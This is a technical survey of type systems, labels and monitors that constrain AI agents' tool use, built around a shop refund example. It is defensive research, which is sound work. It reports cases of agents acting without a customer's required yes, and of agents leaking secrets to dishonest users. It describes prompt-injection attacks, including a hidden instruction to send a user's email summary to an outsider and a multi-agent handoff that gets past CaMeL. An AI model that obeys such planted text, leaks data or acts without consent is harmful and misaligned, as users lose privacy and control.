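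This depends on the user noticing when a contract is too weak. Meijer objects to confirmation boxes because people tire of them and click "Allow" without reading, and the same could happen with contracts. clauz3's documentation says that people should write the rules an agent must not be able to weaken, and the shop's limit on refunds is one such rule.

### An email assistant that plans first

In *Guardians of the Agents*, Meijer applies the approach to an email assistant. A user, Michelle, asks it to fetch and summarise her emails. One email contains instructions, supposedly for legal compliance, to send the summary to an outside address and keep quiet about it. An agent that chooses each call after reading the previous result may obey, and Michelle would then receive an ordinary summary that leaves out that email.

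In Meijer's version, the model writes its plan before any emails are fetched. The plan has three steps: fetch the emails and call the result `emails_fetched`, summarise `emails_fetched` and call the result `email_summary`, and return `email_summary`. The names stand for values that do not exist yet. When the hostile message arrives, the interpreter is already following a fixed plan, so the message cannot add a step.

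The message can still influence the summary, because the summarising tool itself calls a language model. Meijer falls back on conventional guardrails for that call. The plan therefore limits what the assistant does with Michelle's email, but an attacker may still keep a message out of her summary.

Hostile instructions can also reach the model while it is planning, either through a tool's description or from a malicious user who asks for the leak. Meijer adds a source-to-sink rule to prevent this, which forbids data from a particular source from reaching a particular destination. Here the source is the result of the tool that fetches email, and the sink is the body of `send_email` when the recipient is outside the company. The checker follows the data through the plan, from the fetched emails to the summary to the outgoing message, and rejects the plan before it runs. It has to treat a summary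 of private email as private too, or it would lose track of the data at the summarising step.

A small error in such a rule can disable it. The printed rule has `fetch_email` as the source, but the article's first workflow calls the tool `fetch_mail`. A checker that matched names literally would find no source in a plan using `fetch_mail` and would allow the leak.

Nada Amin of Harvard and other academics have published an open-source implementation. According to clauz3's *Guardians Synergies*, it combines source-to-sink rules with rules about the order of tool calls, and uses Z3 to check preconditions and postconditions.

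Meijer argues that checking plans first removes the need to undo anything, since only verified plans run. A monitor that checks one call at a time may block the second call after the first has taken effect. If it lets the shop's assistant cancel an order and then blocks the refund, the customer has neither the goods nor the money. A checker given the whole plan can reject it before the order is cancelled. But a verified plan can still stop halfway, for example if the payment provider is offline, so the shop needs a way to resume or reverse it.

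### The frame condition

Working through the proof in Meijer's file-deletion example reveals a further consequence of the missing frame condition. The deletion tool takes a pattern, and its contract's only postcondition is that no file matching the pattern exists afterwards. The user wants to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, so the task's contract requires that neither exist at the end.

The careful plan calls `delete_file("foo.txt")` and then `delete_file("bar.txt")`. The first call deletes `foo.txt`, but the contract for the second call guarantees only that `bar.txt` is gone and doesn't specify what happens to other files. If the checker knows nothing else about the tool, it cannot rule out that the second call restores `foo.txt`. With these simple contracts, it therefore rejects the careful plan even though it accepts the destructive one.

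If the tool has a frame condition, the checker can prove that `foo.txt` stays deleted after the second call, so the careful plan passes. The `*.txt` plan still passes unless the task has a frame condition too.

| Frame condition on | `delete_file("*.txt")` | Two separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| neither | accepted | rejected |
| the tool only | accepted | accepted |
| the task only | rejected | rejected |
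| the tool and the task | rejected | accepted |

The underlying difficulty is that a description of what an action changes does not specify what stays the same. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this in 1969 as the frame problem. The shop would face it too, because if a contract requires only that the customer with the camera receive 60 euros, a plan that pays 60 euros to every customer satisfies it.

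clauz3 avoids writing frame conditions by describing a program through the list of its effects, and treating anything absent from the list as something that does not happen. A contract can then require that every write be inside one folder, which excludes all other writes at once. The developers have to declare each tool's effects correctly, though, since the solver has no other information about what a tool does.

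### Workflows whose steps are instructions

Each step in Meijer's plans is a tool call with a stated effect. Many agents instead follow workflows made of plain-language instructions, such as "reproduce the bug" and "check the fix". *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models such workflows in Lean and checks them in three layers.

The structural layer finds faults such as a step that reads a variable no earlier step has produced. The semantic layer gives each step a precondition and a postcondition, and checks that earlier steps establish what later ones need. In one faulty workflow, a step needed a list of `passages` and a `summary` to write an answer, but the previous step produced only `snippets`. The trajectory layer examines the record of an actual run to find the step where the run went wrong. It tests exact conditions in Lean or Python and uses a language model to check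 the others.

Nobody can prove that a language model will carry out an instruction, so the semantic layer assumes only that the model can produce a result that meets a step's postcondition if the precondition holds, but not that it will. If a workflow passes the check, its steps fit together, but any particular run may still fail. A language model also writes the conditions from the instructions, so it may misread one and give the checker the wrong condition.

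To test whether the semantic check is useful, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write workflows for two benchmarks. For each benchmark, they randomly picked three workflows that passed the check and three that failed it. Five other models then ran these workflows on 50 hard programming problems from SWE-Bench Verified and 100 multiple-choice questions about AI papers.

| Task | Workflows that passed | Workflows that failed | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
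|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems solved | 58.3% | 43.5% | 14.8 (10.0 to 19.6) |
| Questions answered correctly | 36.6% | 27.5% | 9.1 (5.7 to 13.1) |

With only three workflows in each group, other differences between them may explain part of the gap. A repair experiment isolates the effect of the check better, though it covered only one workflow and one model. In one of the failing workflows, the steps could not see the earlier conversation. After Wang and colleagues changed this, the workflow passed the check, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of 50 programming problems (62%) instead of 26 (52%).

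Wang and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 score the workflows without Lean. The three programming workflows that had passed the Lean check scored 2, 0 and 8 points, and the three that had failed scored 4, 5 and 8. GPT-5.5's scores agreed better with the Lean check on the paper-reading workflows. Wang and colleagues report that the model often missed which information each step could access.

A second system, LeanEvolve, uses the results of the trajectory layer to rewrite a workflow after a failed run, and then tries the same problem again. This raised the share of programming problems solved from 56.9% to 64.4%. But LeanEvolve had access to the software test results and had another attempt, which would probably have helped even without the formal check. The comparison on paper-reading questions is fairer, because it is between rewriting with the trajectory check and rewriting by a language model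 alone, and neither method used test results. Of the 20 questions that had initially failed, rewriting with the trajectory check solved about 7 percentage points more, a difference of only one or two questions.

These experiments all measure whether an agent completes its task, not whether the checks prevent harmful actions. In the shop, Lean4Agent could find a step that uses a refund amount nobody has calculated. But the shop would still need a check on the refund tool itself to prevent a forbidden refund.

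### Who writes the proofs

Proof-carrying code requires the producer, here the language model, to find the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses for such models. If a model invents nonsense, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Meijer adds that people need not find the plan language comfortable, because machines write the plan and the proof, and another machine checks the proof.

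The cost of proofs has long kept this approach out of ordinary software. In May 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) still found verified code too expensive for most production use. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026).

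Rocq (the proof assistant formerly named Coq) checked the proofs, so no person had to check all those lines, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report. The proofs cover 239 entry points into the libraries. The work also uncovered bugs that years of testing had missed, including an image decoder bug that appears only with an input of about 64 megabytes. The guarantees apply only to single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors in a model of Linux, and only to the properties and inputs specified in each proof.

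Every request to the shop's assistant produces a new plan that must be checked while a customer waits, whereas a library needs a new proof only when its code changes. But the proofs for plans are much smaller. The one for `countChars` is a single line, and a solver can check many rules without a written proof. *Return of the Theorem* (Meijer, 2026) proposes using a solver this way, with rules in a simple if-then form called Horn clauses. Making proofs easier to produce may matter more for the interpreter and the tools, because a team can verify these once and every plan relies on them.

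Somebody still has to decide what to prove. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that AI companies hope to cut verification from years to hours or days. Metz also reports that verification cannot start without a formal specification, and that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong. In Anthropic's project, Claude derived the specifications from the libraries' existing tests, and most developers agree that a library should not crash. A shop has no comparable tests for what its assistant may do.

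### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

The main objection to planning in advance is that an agent often has to read something before it knows what to do. AI Engineer's *Agent Engineering* gives the example of investigating a failed computing job. If the error is a missing file, the agent may next inspect the job that should have produced it. If two data fields are incompatible, comparing the data formats makes more sense. The shop's assistant has the same problem with a customer's message, which may ask for a refund, complain about a late parcel or do both.

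Meijer acknowledges that nobody has formally measured how planning first affects an agent's usefulness, but he expects writing plans as code to help models reason. clauz3's developers leave open whether it suits coding agents.

A plan can contain branches to handle values that aren't known in advance. In an example from ClauZ3, the user asks an agent to pay a bill, up to a limit of $500. The agent writes a program that looks up the balance and pays the balance or $500, whichever is smaller. The solver can prove that every branch stays within the limit without knowing the balance. This works as long as the model can anticipate the cases. The solver also has to reason about all the relevant branches, so the contract language must stay fairly simple.

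If there are too many cases to list, the plan can use a separate step to interpret the message. *Agent Engineering* suggests that a fixed workflow can hand an investigation to an agent and require a structured finding before it continues. In the shop, a model without tools could read the customer's message and return `refund`, `delivery` or `other`, and the plan would have a checked branch for each. A hostile message might still get the wrong label, but it could not create a new branch. If the refund branch tests the order record, the message can at most trigger a refund that the shop's rules already allow. That refund could still be a mistake, for instance if the customer had returned the camera for an exchange.

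The agent could also work in rounds, reading first and then writing a new plan for the checker. This restores most of its flexibility, but the model has now seen the hostile text, which can influence the steps in the new plan. The source-to-sink rule would still stop the assistant from forwarding Michelle's email to an outsider. It would not stop the assistant from deleting her messages, because no rule in the example mentions deletion. Typed systems that let an agent alternate between reading and acting therefore have to track which values came from untrusted text and what each value may influence.

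## Permissions and data flow tracked in types

There are two main ways to track permissions and data flow. One uses capabilities, which are unforgeable values that give any code holding them permission to use a resource. A type can list the capabilities that a piece of code uses. The other way is to label each piece of data with where it came from and who may see it.

### Capabilities in the type of the code

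Microsoft advises developers to assume that anything an agent can do for its user, it can also do by mistake or for an attacker. It therefore helps to give an agent only the permissions its current task needs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that does this. The agent writes short programs in Scala 3 instead of calling tools one at a time, and each program runs only if it passes the compiler's checks.

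In Scala, a capability is an ordinary object, such as an open file or a connection to a mail server. The type of a function records which capabilities the function uses. Suppose that in the shop, `mail` is the capability to send email:

```
(text: String) => mail.send(customer, text)   // String ->{mail} Receipt
(o: Order)     => o.total - o.refunded        // Order -> Int
```

The names in braces are the function's capture set. The first function can send email when called, so its capture set contains `mail`. The second has an empty capture set, which makes it pure, meaning it can calculate a result but has no effects. Capture sets make the type more informative than Lean's `IO`. If a developer requires a function of type `Order -> Int`, the compiler rejects any function that sends email.

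TACIT also uses capture sets to make permissions temporary. An agent that needs files calls this function, shown in shortened form:

```
def requestFileSystem[T](root: String)(block: FileSystem^ => T): T
```

The agent names a folder and supplies a block of code, which has access to the folder while it runs. (The `^` marks the file system as a tracked capability.) The compiler rejects the program if the block returns a function that would read a file after the block ends. That function would have the file system in its capture set, and the result type `T` cannot refer to something that exists only inside the block. The library, not the compiler, checks which files the code opens, and it refuses any path outside the folder at run time. TACIT similarly grants access to commands and internet hosts, using lists of permitted ones.

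*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the same research group, varies permissions between the phases of a task. The agent's code can use only what the surrounding program makes available at the point where the program calls the agent. The shop's program could make order records available in one phase and the mail connection in the next, so that code written in the first phase could not email what it read. But if the records were still available in the second phase, the assistant could email them. Preventing that requires a restriction on the data itself.

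### Sealed data

TACIT wraps sensitive data in a container called `Classified`. Its most important operation is `map`, which applies a function to the contents and seals the result:

```
class Classified[T]:
  def map[U](f: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

The arrow `->` means that `map` accepts only pure functions. Suppose `iban` is a customer's sealed bank account number:

```
iban.map(s => s.takeRight(4))                  // accepted
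iban.map(s => { mail.send(supplier, s); s })   // rejected
```

The first line produces the last four characters of the number, still sealed. The compiler rejects the second line because the function has `mail` in its capture set. The function could not save the number to a file either, since `requestFileSystem` needs a capability that pure code lacks.

For work such as summarising a contract, TACIT provides a second, local language model that the owner trusts. It accepts sealed text and returns a sealed answer, so an agent running on an outside company's model can request a summary without seeing the contract or the summary. When the program prints a sealed value, the user sees the contents but the agent sees only asterisks. In LACUNA, the local model can also write code inside `map` after reading the contents, and the compiler applies the same rule to that code.

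The wrapper protects only data that somebody has marked as sensitive. TACIT seals files in designated folders, so a password saved anywhere else is an ordinary string. Sealing also doesn't prevent misuse that leaks no secrets. Text planted in a customer's message could still lead the shop's assistant to misuse a capability it legitimately holds, for example by sending a refund to the wrong person, which need not reveal any sealed data.

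### How TACIT performed

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of access keys, customer data and confidential documents. They combined 12 routine tasks with 10 kinds of planted instruction, which gave 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user asked for the secrets outright or pretended to have the authority to see them. They ran each of two models through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets sealed and once with them in plain text.

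| Model | Secrets | Trials without a leak (of 131) | Routine tasks done correctly (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | sealed | 100% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | plain text | 98.5% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | sealed | 100% | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | plain text | 91.6% | 88.3% |

Most of the leaks came from the 11 trials with a dishonest user. MiniMax M2.5 leaked secrets in eight of them and Sonnet in two. Sealing the secrets did not reduce the number of tasks completed. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Sonnet did worse with plain text because it often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about a planted instruction. But the test suited the design, since all the secrets were in marked folders and the trusted model could do the sensitive work.

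They also tested whether writing typed Scala makes agents less capable. On τ²-bench, three models solved between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points more tasks in Scala than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 GitHub issues, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% in Scala and 43.3% with ordinary tools. These benchmarks have no secrets to seal, so they measure how writing typed code affects performance, but not how refusals affect it.

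The drop in task success can be large. With LACUNA, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% of 392 τ²-bench tasks, compared with 90.0% for the same model with ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues call this "on par", but the model solved about 55 fewer tasks with LACUNA. LACUNA gives the model's code more control over the agent than TACIT does, and the tests used different models, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

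Odersky and colleagues also adapted TACIT to AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in office work, banking, travel and Slack messaging, in which attackers plant instructions in the data that tools return. Two models each faced 963 attacks, and one attack in total succeeded by AgentDojo's scoring. In that case, the agent booked the hotel its user wanted but also quoted reviews containing a planted recommendation for another hotel. The experiment compared TACIT with CaMeL, an earlier defence, but not with an unprotected agent, so it doesn't show how much of the resistance came from the types and how much from the models.

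### The expected type as an access policy

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova take a related approach in *Language-Based Agent Control*. They use Haskell, a language in which, as in Lean, a program's type shows whether it has effects. Their system, ELBA, adds a single function to the language:

```
agent :: Defs -> Prompt -> t
```

`Defs` lists the operations the agent may use, `Prompt` is the request, and `t` is the result type the surrounding program expects. The model writes a Haskell program, and the compiler checks it against `t` before it runs. If the check fails, the model receives the error message and tries again.

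The expected type is also the access policy for that call. If it is `Int`, the agent's program can only calculate a whole number. A program that deleted files first would have an `IO` type, which does not match `Int`.

Most agents need some effects, so the developer defines a new effect type that includes only the permitted ones. The bibliography agent must produce a program of type `BibIO ()`, which can search the DBLP database, fetch an entry and append an entry to the bibliography. The program cannot use Haskell's general function for writing files, because that function has type `IO`. The append operation accepts only a `Trusted Bib`, the abstract type for DBLP entries, so the agent can sort and filter entries but cannot make one up.

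On 100 bibliography tasks, Zhou and colleagues found no false authors, years or identifiers in the 925 citations ELBA produced, while 19 of the 1,002 citations from an ordinary agent with a web search tool had such errors. The type guarantees where an entry came from, but the agent may still cite a real paper that has little to do with the topic.

The agent's program can also call `agent`, for example to decide what to do after seeing the first search result. Because this inner call is part of a `BibIO` program, the compiler requires a `BibIO` program from the sub-agent too. The parent can restrict the sub-agent further by asking only for an `Int`. It cannot loosen the restriction by asking for an `IO` program, for the same reason it cannot write arbitrary files itself. The shop's assistant could use this to have a sub-agent work out the amount of a refund without being able to pay it. TACIT's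 design also lets an agent pass on only part of its permissions, although Odersky and colleagues have not yet tested it with several agents.

Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the type system guarantees about the tool calls of ordinary programs also holds for programs that call agents. The proof replaces each agent call with an ordinary function that gets code from the model, checks it and runs it if it passes. If the code contains further agent calls, the proof replaces those too, and a limit on nesting ensures that the replacement ends. The result is an ordinary program that makes the same tool calls, so the original guarantee applies. The proof does not depend on what the model writes, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker controls the model completely.

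### Labels on data

Capabilities limit what an agent can do, but planted text can still steer it within those limits. Labels address this by recording how far each value can be trusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, a system built at Microsoft that uses such labels. Microsoft announced the release of Fides as part of a developer toolkit in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

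In Fides, each value has two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the value. If the agent derives a value z from x and y, z is untrusted if either x or y is, and its permitted readers are those who may read both:

```
readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
```

Suppose Ana and the shop's owner may read Ana's order, and the owner and a technician may read the repair notes. Only the owner may read an email based on both the order and the notes, so the assistant cannot send it to Ana.

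Fides checks the labels against two basic rules before each tool call. It allows an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced it. It allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read the contents. A developer can relax the second rule when the decision to send depends only on trusted data, on the assumption that the user intended to send the message.

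The first rule quickly becomes a problem, because a model's proposals may depend on everything in the conversation. After the model has read one email from a stranger, all its later proposals are untrusted. Fides avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables. The planning model sees only a variable's name, but it can pass the variable to a tool. If the user asks for three emails to be summarized and the summary sent to a colleague, the planning model passes the emails to a separate model that has no tools, receives the summary as another variable, and passes that variable to the messaging tool. As in Meijer's email assistant, the emails can affect the summary but not the choice of steps.

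Sometimes the planner needs to know something about the contents, such as whether an email proposes a meeting. In Fides, the planner can ask the separate model for an answer of a restricted type. Fides ranks types by how much information they can carry, from `bool` (yes or no) through fixed lists of options to `string`, and includes the type in the label. An access policy can then allow an untrusted yes or no to influence an action while excluding untrusted text. A yes or no carries at most one bit, which is too little for an instruction, although planted text could still change the answer. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their benchmark tests because most of the tasks did not need them, so the results don't show how well restricted answers work.

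*ChainCaps* (2026) records which destinations each value may still reach, arguing that a label such as "secret" is too coarse. A shop could use this to let a customer's address go to the courier but not to its newsletter provider.

ELBA takes its labels from LIO, a Haskell library. A program using LIO has a current label that changes with each thing it reads. After the program reads an untrusted web page, LIO stops it from writing to any destination that requires trusted data. LIO checks this while the program runs. The type ensures only that all the program's effects go through LIO, so none can bypass the check.

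LIO can also run part of a program separately and return its result sealed, without changing the label of the rest of the program. ELBA uses this to let a sub-agent read a hostile page for its parent. The sub-agent keeps the tools that its current label allows, whereas in Fides the separate model that reads untrusted text has no tools.

### CaMeL

Like Meijer's email assistant, CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) plans before it reads any untrusted data. One model writes the whole plan as a Python program, and a second model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted data (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026).

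An interpreter runs the plan and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that these tags are the basis for allowing or denying each tool call. In CaMeL, these tags are called capabilities, but they are closer to labels, because holding a tagged value does not by itself give permission to do anything. *SPA* (2026) describes the tags as richer than simple ordered labels, because each tool can have its own rule about sources and recipients.

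| System | What carries the permission | When the check happens | Can the model plan new steps after reading untrusted data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACIT | capabilities in the type of the code | before the code runs, with paths and hosts checked at run time | yes, within its capabilities |
| ELBA with LIO | the expected type and labels on data | types before the code runs, labels at run time | yes, with fewer permissions |
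| Fides | labels on data and on the conversation | at run time, before each tool call | yes, with fewer permissions |
| CaMeL | tags on data | at run time, at each tool call | no, it can only follow branches it has already planned |

Code that fails a type check has no effects, which is the same advantage Meijer claims for checking plans. But only a run-time check can use facts that are unknown until the code runs, such as who is in a chat group when the agent posts to it.

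### When one agent instructs another

Labels protect a team of agents only if they are kept when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction for the agents to send the information to an outsider as well.

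The first two agents treated the planted text as data, as CaMeL requires. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treated the entire request as an instruction from its user. It therefore planned an extra email and sent the applicants' details to the outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues argue that almost any such team has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data. An agent that has read the data can pass it to a sub-agent as part of an instruction. If it has no sub-agents, it can return the data to its parent, which can then include it in the next instruction.

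They solve this by splitting each request into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving agent's planner sees only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested this on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with 949 attack trials for each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of trials without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with the split requests. Models differed widely without any protection: no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, while 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1.

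### The cost in completed tasks

The four models that Zhou and colleagues tested also resisted every attack in AgentDojo's Slack tasks, even without an access policy. To find out what would happen if an attack got through, the researchers simulated the worst case. Whenever a sub-agent received planted text, they removed its real task and left only that text as its instructions. They ran all 105 combinations of task and attack seven times, for 735 runs per model.

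| Model | Attacks resisted, no access policy | Attacks resisted, with access policy | Tasks completed, no access policy | Tasks completed, with access policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

AgentDojo counted 29 runs as successful attacks because the agent opened a particular web address. Zhou and colleagues reviewed these runs by hand and found that no data had leaked, so they count them as resisted. With the protection, the share of tasks completed fell sharply, from 67–76% to 40–48%.

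Access policies reduced CaMeL's task completion more than ELBA's. Without attacks, the four models made 84 attempts at the Slack tasks with each system. ELBA completed 64 and CaMeL 61 when neither had an access policy, but with access policies ELBA completed 37 and CaMeL 20. Most of CaMeL's loss on these tasks therefore came from its rules about data, and little from having to plan before reading. The two systems used different rules, which may explain part of ELBA's lead. ELBA also took about three times as long, because its agents call the model again as they read.

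Planning before reading lowers task completion more on other tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks for teams of agents, without enforcing any rules about data. Running CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest. The loss from planning first may continue to shrink as models get better at writing plans.

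TACIT's results on AgentDojo are mixed compared with CaMeL's. With the model o4-mini-high, CaMeL completed more tasks in all four settings, including 81.4% of the office tasks against TACIT's 52.9%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL was slightly ahead on office and Slack tasks, and TACIT was slightly ahead on banking. The difference was much larger on travel tasks, where TACIT completed 64.3% and CaMeL 1.4%.

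### Safe actions that the rules block

Costa and colleagues examined the tasks that Fides failed. Some failures came from model errors, such as confusing two variables, but in most cases Fides had blocked the task as intended. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to pay a bill. Fides blocks the payment because the file is untrusted. If an attacker had planted a demand for money in the file, the agent would have proposed the same kind of payment with the same labels. A checker that uses only the tool and the labels cannot distinguish the two payments, so it can stop the theft only by also blocking the bill payment.

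How often this happens depends on the work. Costa and colleagues found that 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks require the agent to read the data before deciding what to do, compared with about 43% of its Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks. Zhou and colleagues measured losses only on Slack tasks, so an assistant that mostly does office work would probably lose less.

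If no untrusted text could influence a refund, the shop's assistant could never pay one that a customer had requested, because customers ask for refunds by email and every such email is untrusted. As with the refund branch in a plan, the shop can let an untrusted email prompt a refund as long as `issue_refund` still requires its evidence from the order record. This works only if the assistant can determine from the records whether the action is acceptable, which it could not do for a customer's request to send the parcel to a different address.

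In such cases the agent can ask a person. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that this changes how the losses should be counted. Earlier studies compared protected agents working alone with unprotected agents, but companies often require a person to approve every consequential action of an unprotected agent. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted only the AgentDojo tasks that an agent could finish without asking anyone. With the model o3-mini, an agent without labels finished 24.3% of tasks this way, Fides 50.1%, and their own agent, Prudentia, 59.1%. Prudentia builds on Fides but also tells the model the rules and labels, so that the model can look for a plan that needs no approval.

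Prudentia can also ask the user to declare a piece of untrusted data trustworthy. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten tasks. If the user vouches for the email, the agent can do all ten without asking for approval each time. But if an attacker has added an eleventh and the user overlooks it, the agent can do that one without approval too.

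## Constraints on the order and history of actions

Data labels record where a value came from, but many ordinary rules depend on what the agent and the customer have already done. For example, the shop's assistant should confirm a customer's identity before showing an order, use each confirmation only once, and keep the day's refunds within a budget. Sometimes a database field records the relevant history, as with `Arrived o`. But a customer's "yes" from a minute ago may not be in any record, so the specification has to track it, either in the types of values or through rules about the whole sequence of tool calls.

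### States in the type

With typestate, the operations available on an object depend on what has already happened to it. The rule against refunds before the return has arrived can take this form (leaving out the `IO` that marks effects):

```
inductive Stage where
  | waiting | arrived | refunded

start        : Order → Case .waiting
check_parcel : Case .waiting → Case .waiting ⊕ Case .arrived
issue_refund : Case .arrived → Amount → Case .refunded
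```

The type of a refund case names its stage. The symbol `⊕` means "one or the other". Only `check_parcel`, which queries the warehouse, can produce a `Case .arrived`. The checker rejects a program that passes a new case straight to `issue_refund`, because the case has type `Case .waiting`, not `Case .arrived`. As with `Order`, the programmer has to hide the constructor so that no other code can create a case at a later stage.

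One gap remains. Suppose `c` is a case whose parcel has arrived:

```
let first  := issue_refund c 60
let second := issue_refund c 60    -- also accepted
```

Lean accepts the second line because `c` still has the type `Case .arrived`. A linear type prevents this by requiring the program to use each value exactly once. The first refund uses up `c`, so the second is an error. A linear confirmation would likewise work for only one change. For a budget, the type can also include the amount left:

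```
pay : (1 b : Budget n) → (a : Nat) → a ≤ n → Budget (n - a)
```

The `1` marks an argument as linear, a feature Lean lacks. After paying 60 euros from a `Budget 100`, the program has only a `Budget 40`. But linearity applies only within one program. Two conversations could each start a case for order 17, so the shop still needs to check the condition inside its database write.

Session types do the same for conversations. The type sets out the order of messages, and a checker tests whether each side's program follows it. The assistant's side of a refund might look like this:

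```
!Amount . ?{ yes : !Receipt . end,  no : end }
```

The assistant sends an amount (`!`) and receives a yes or a no (`?`). After a yes it sends a receipt, and after a no the session ends.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) points out that these methods assume every party is a program that a checker can examine, but a language model is not such a program. Either the model has to write a program for the checker, or something has to enforce the order of steps while the model runs.

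### AeonBox

Fonseca, in *AeonBox*, proposes having the model write programs for an agent that works with GitHub, a site where developers store code. AeonBox uses liquid types, which are refinement types whose predicates stay within a logic that a solver can decide automatically. In simplified notation, its main operations are:

```
repoRead : (1 s : Session) → (r : Repo) →
           { s2 : Session | tainted s2 = (private r || tainted s) }

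createIssuePublic : (1 s : { s : Session | not (tainted s) }) →
                    ... → Issue
```

A session starts untainted. Reading a private repository uses up the session and returns a tainted one. Only an untainted session can create a public issue (a bug report or request that anyone can read). In Fonseca's example, the agent encounters a planted instruction to publish the contents of its largest private repository. The agent writes a program that reads the repository and then creates an issue, and the checker rejects it before the program reads anything.

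This needs both features, because with liquid types alone the program could keep the old, untainted session and use it to create the issue. Creating a new session would also get around the rule, so AeonBox lets only the harness do that. The rule is coarse, because after reading any private code the agent can't publish even an unrelated comment. AeonBox is still a proposal without measurements, so it is unclear how often the rule would block legitimate work.

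### Protocols enforced while the agent runs

Concordat, Sikaroudi's Python library, enforces the order of steps at run time. The developer declares in which state each tool is available and which state follows. In the refund agent example, the model can at first only verify the customer's identity, then only propose an amount, and then only wait for a person to approve it. The library offers the model only the tools allowed in the current state and rejects any other call. When the developer defines the protocol, the library also checks it for problems such as states that cannot lead to an ending.

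Sikaroudi tested the library on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, where the agent must get an explicit yes before changing a booking. The simulated customers normally agree readily, so Sikaroudi told them to push back the first time with phrases like "just do it and stop asking". An ordinary agent then made changes without a yes in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and in 13 of 50 runs with gpt-4.1. In the first round with Haiku, 13 runs included such a change, and the benchmark gave 8 of them full marks because the booking ended up as the customer wanted.

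There were no such changes with Concordat, but this follows from the design, because the library and the measurement used the same test for whether the customer had said yes. The test looks for a keyword, so it would accept "yes, but not that one". A yes also unlocked every tool that changes data until the customer's next message, so the agent could have made a different change, or several. A linear confirmation that names the change would rule out both.

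Concordat had little effect on the number of tasks completed. With Haiku, Concordat's agent completed 105 of the 128 runs and the ordinary agent completed 112. With gpt-4.1, Concordat's agent completed 22 of 50 and the ordinary agent completed 20. Neither difference is statistically significant. In most of the Haiku runs that only the ordinary agent completed, Concordat's agent ended by handing the impatient customer to a human.

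### Rules about traces

The main alternative to putting history in types is to write rules about the trace. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is the standard notation. It adds words about time to ordinary logic: `G` means "at every step", `F` "at some later step", `X` "at the next step" and `U` "until". Some versions also look backwards, with `O` for "at some step so far". The shop's rule then becomes:

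```
G (refund → O arrived)
```

The rule allows a refund at a given step only if the parcel has arrived by that step. The formula `(¬refund) U arrived`, "no refund until arrival", is stricter than the owner intends, although it looks equivalent. In LTL, "until" requires the parcel to arrive eventually, so a customer who never sends it back would break the rule even if the shop paid nothing.

Another weakness of basic LTL is that `arrived` and `refund` are only true or false at each step, so the arrival of order 18 would permit a refund for order 17. First-order versions of the logic solve this by letting a rule begin with "for every order o".

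A runtime monitor can enforce such rules. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, describe one for a shop. The agent looks up an order, checks the return policy and then tries to issue a refund. The monitor has recorded that the customer has not yet shipped the item back, so it blocks the refund, and the agent asks for confirmation of the return instead. The monitor can keep a short summary of the facts established and the checks still outstanding, so it doesn't have to search the whole trace each time. *ToolGate* (2026) keeps such a summary as a typed record of verified facts and tests each tool's precondition against it.

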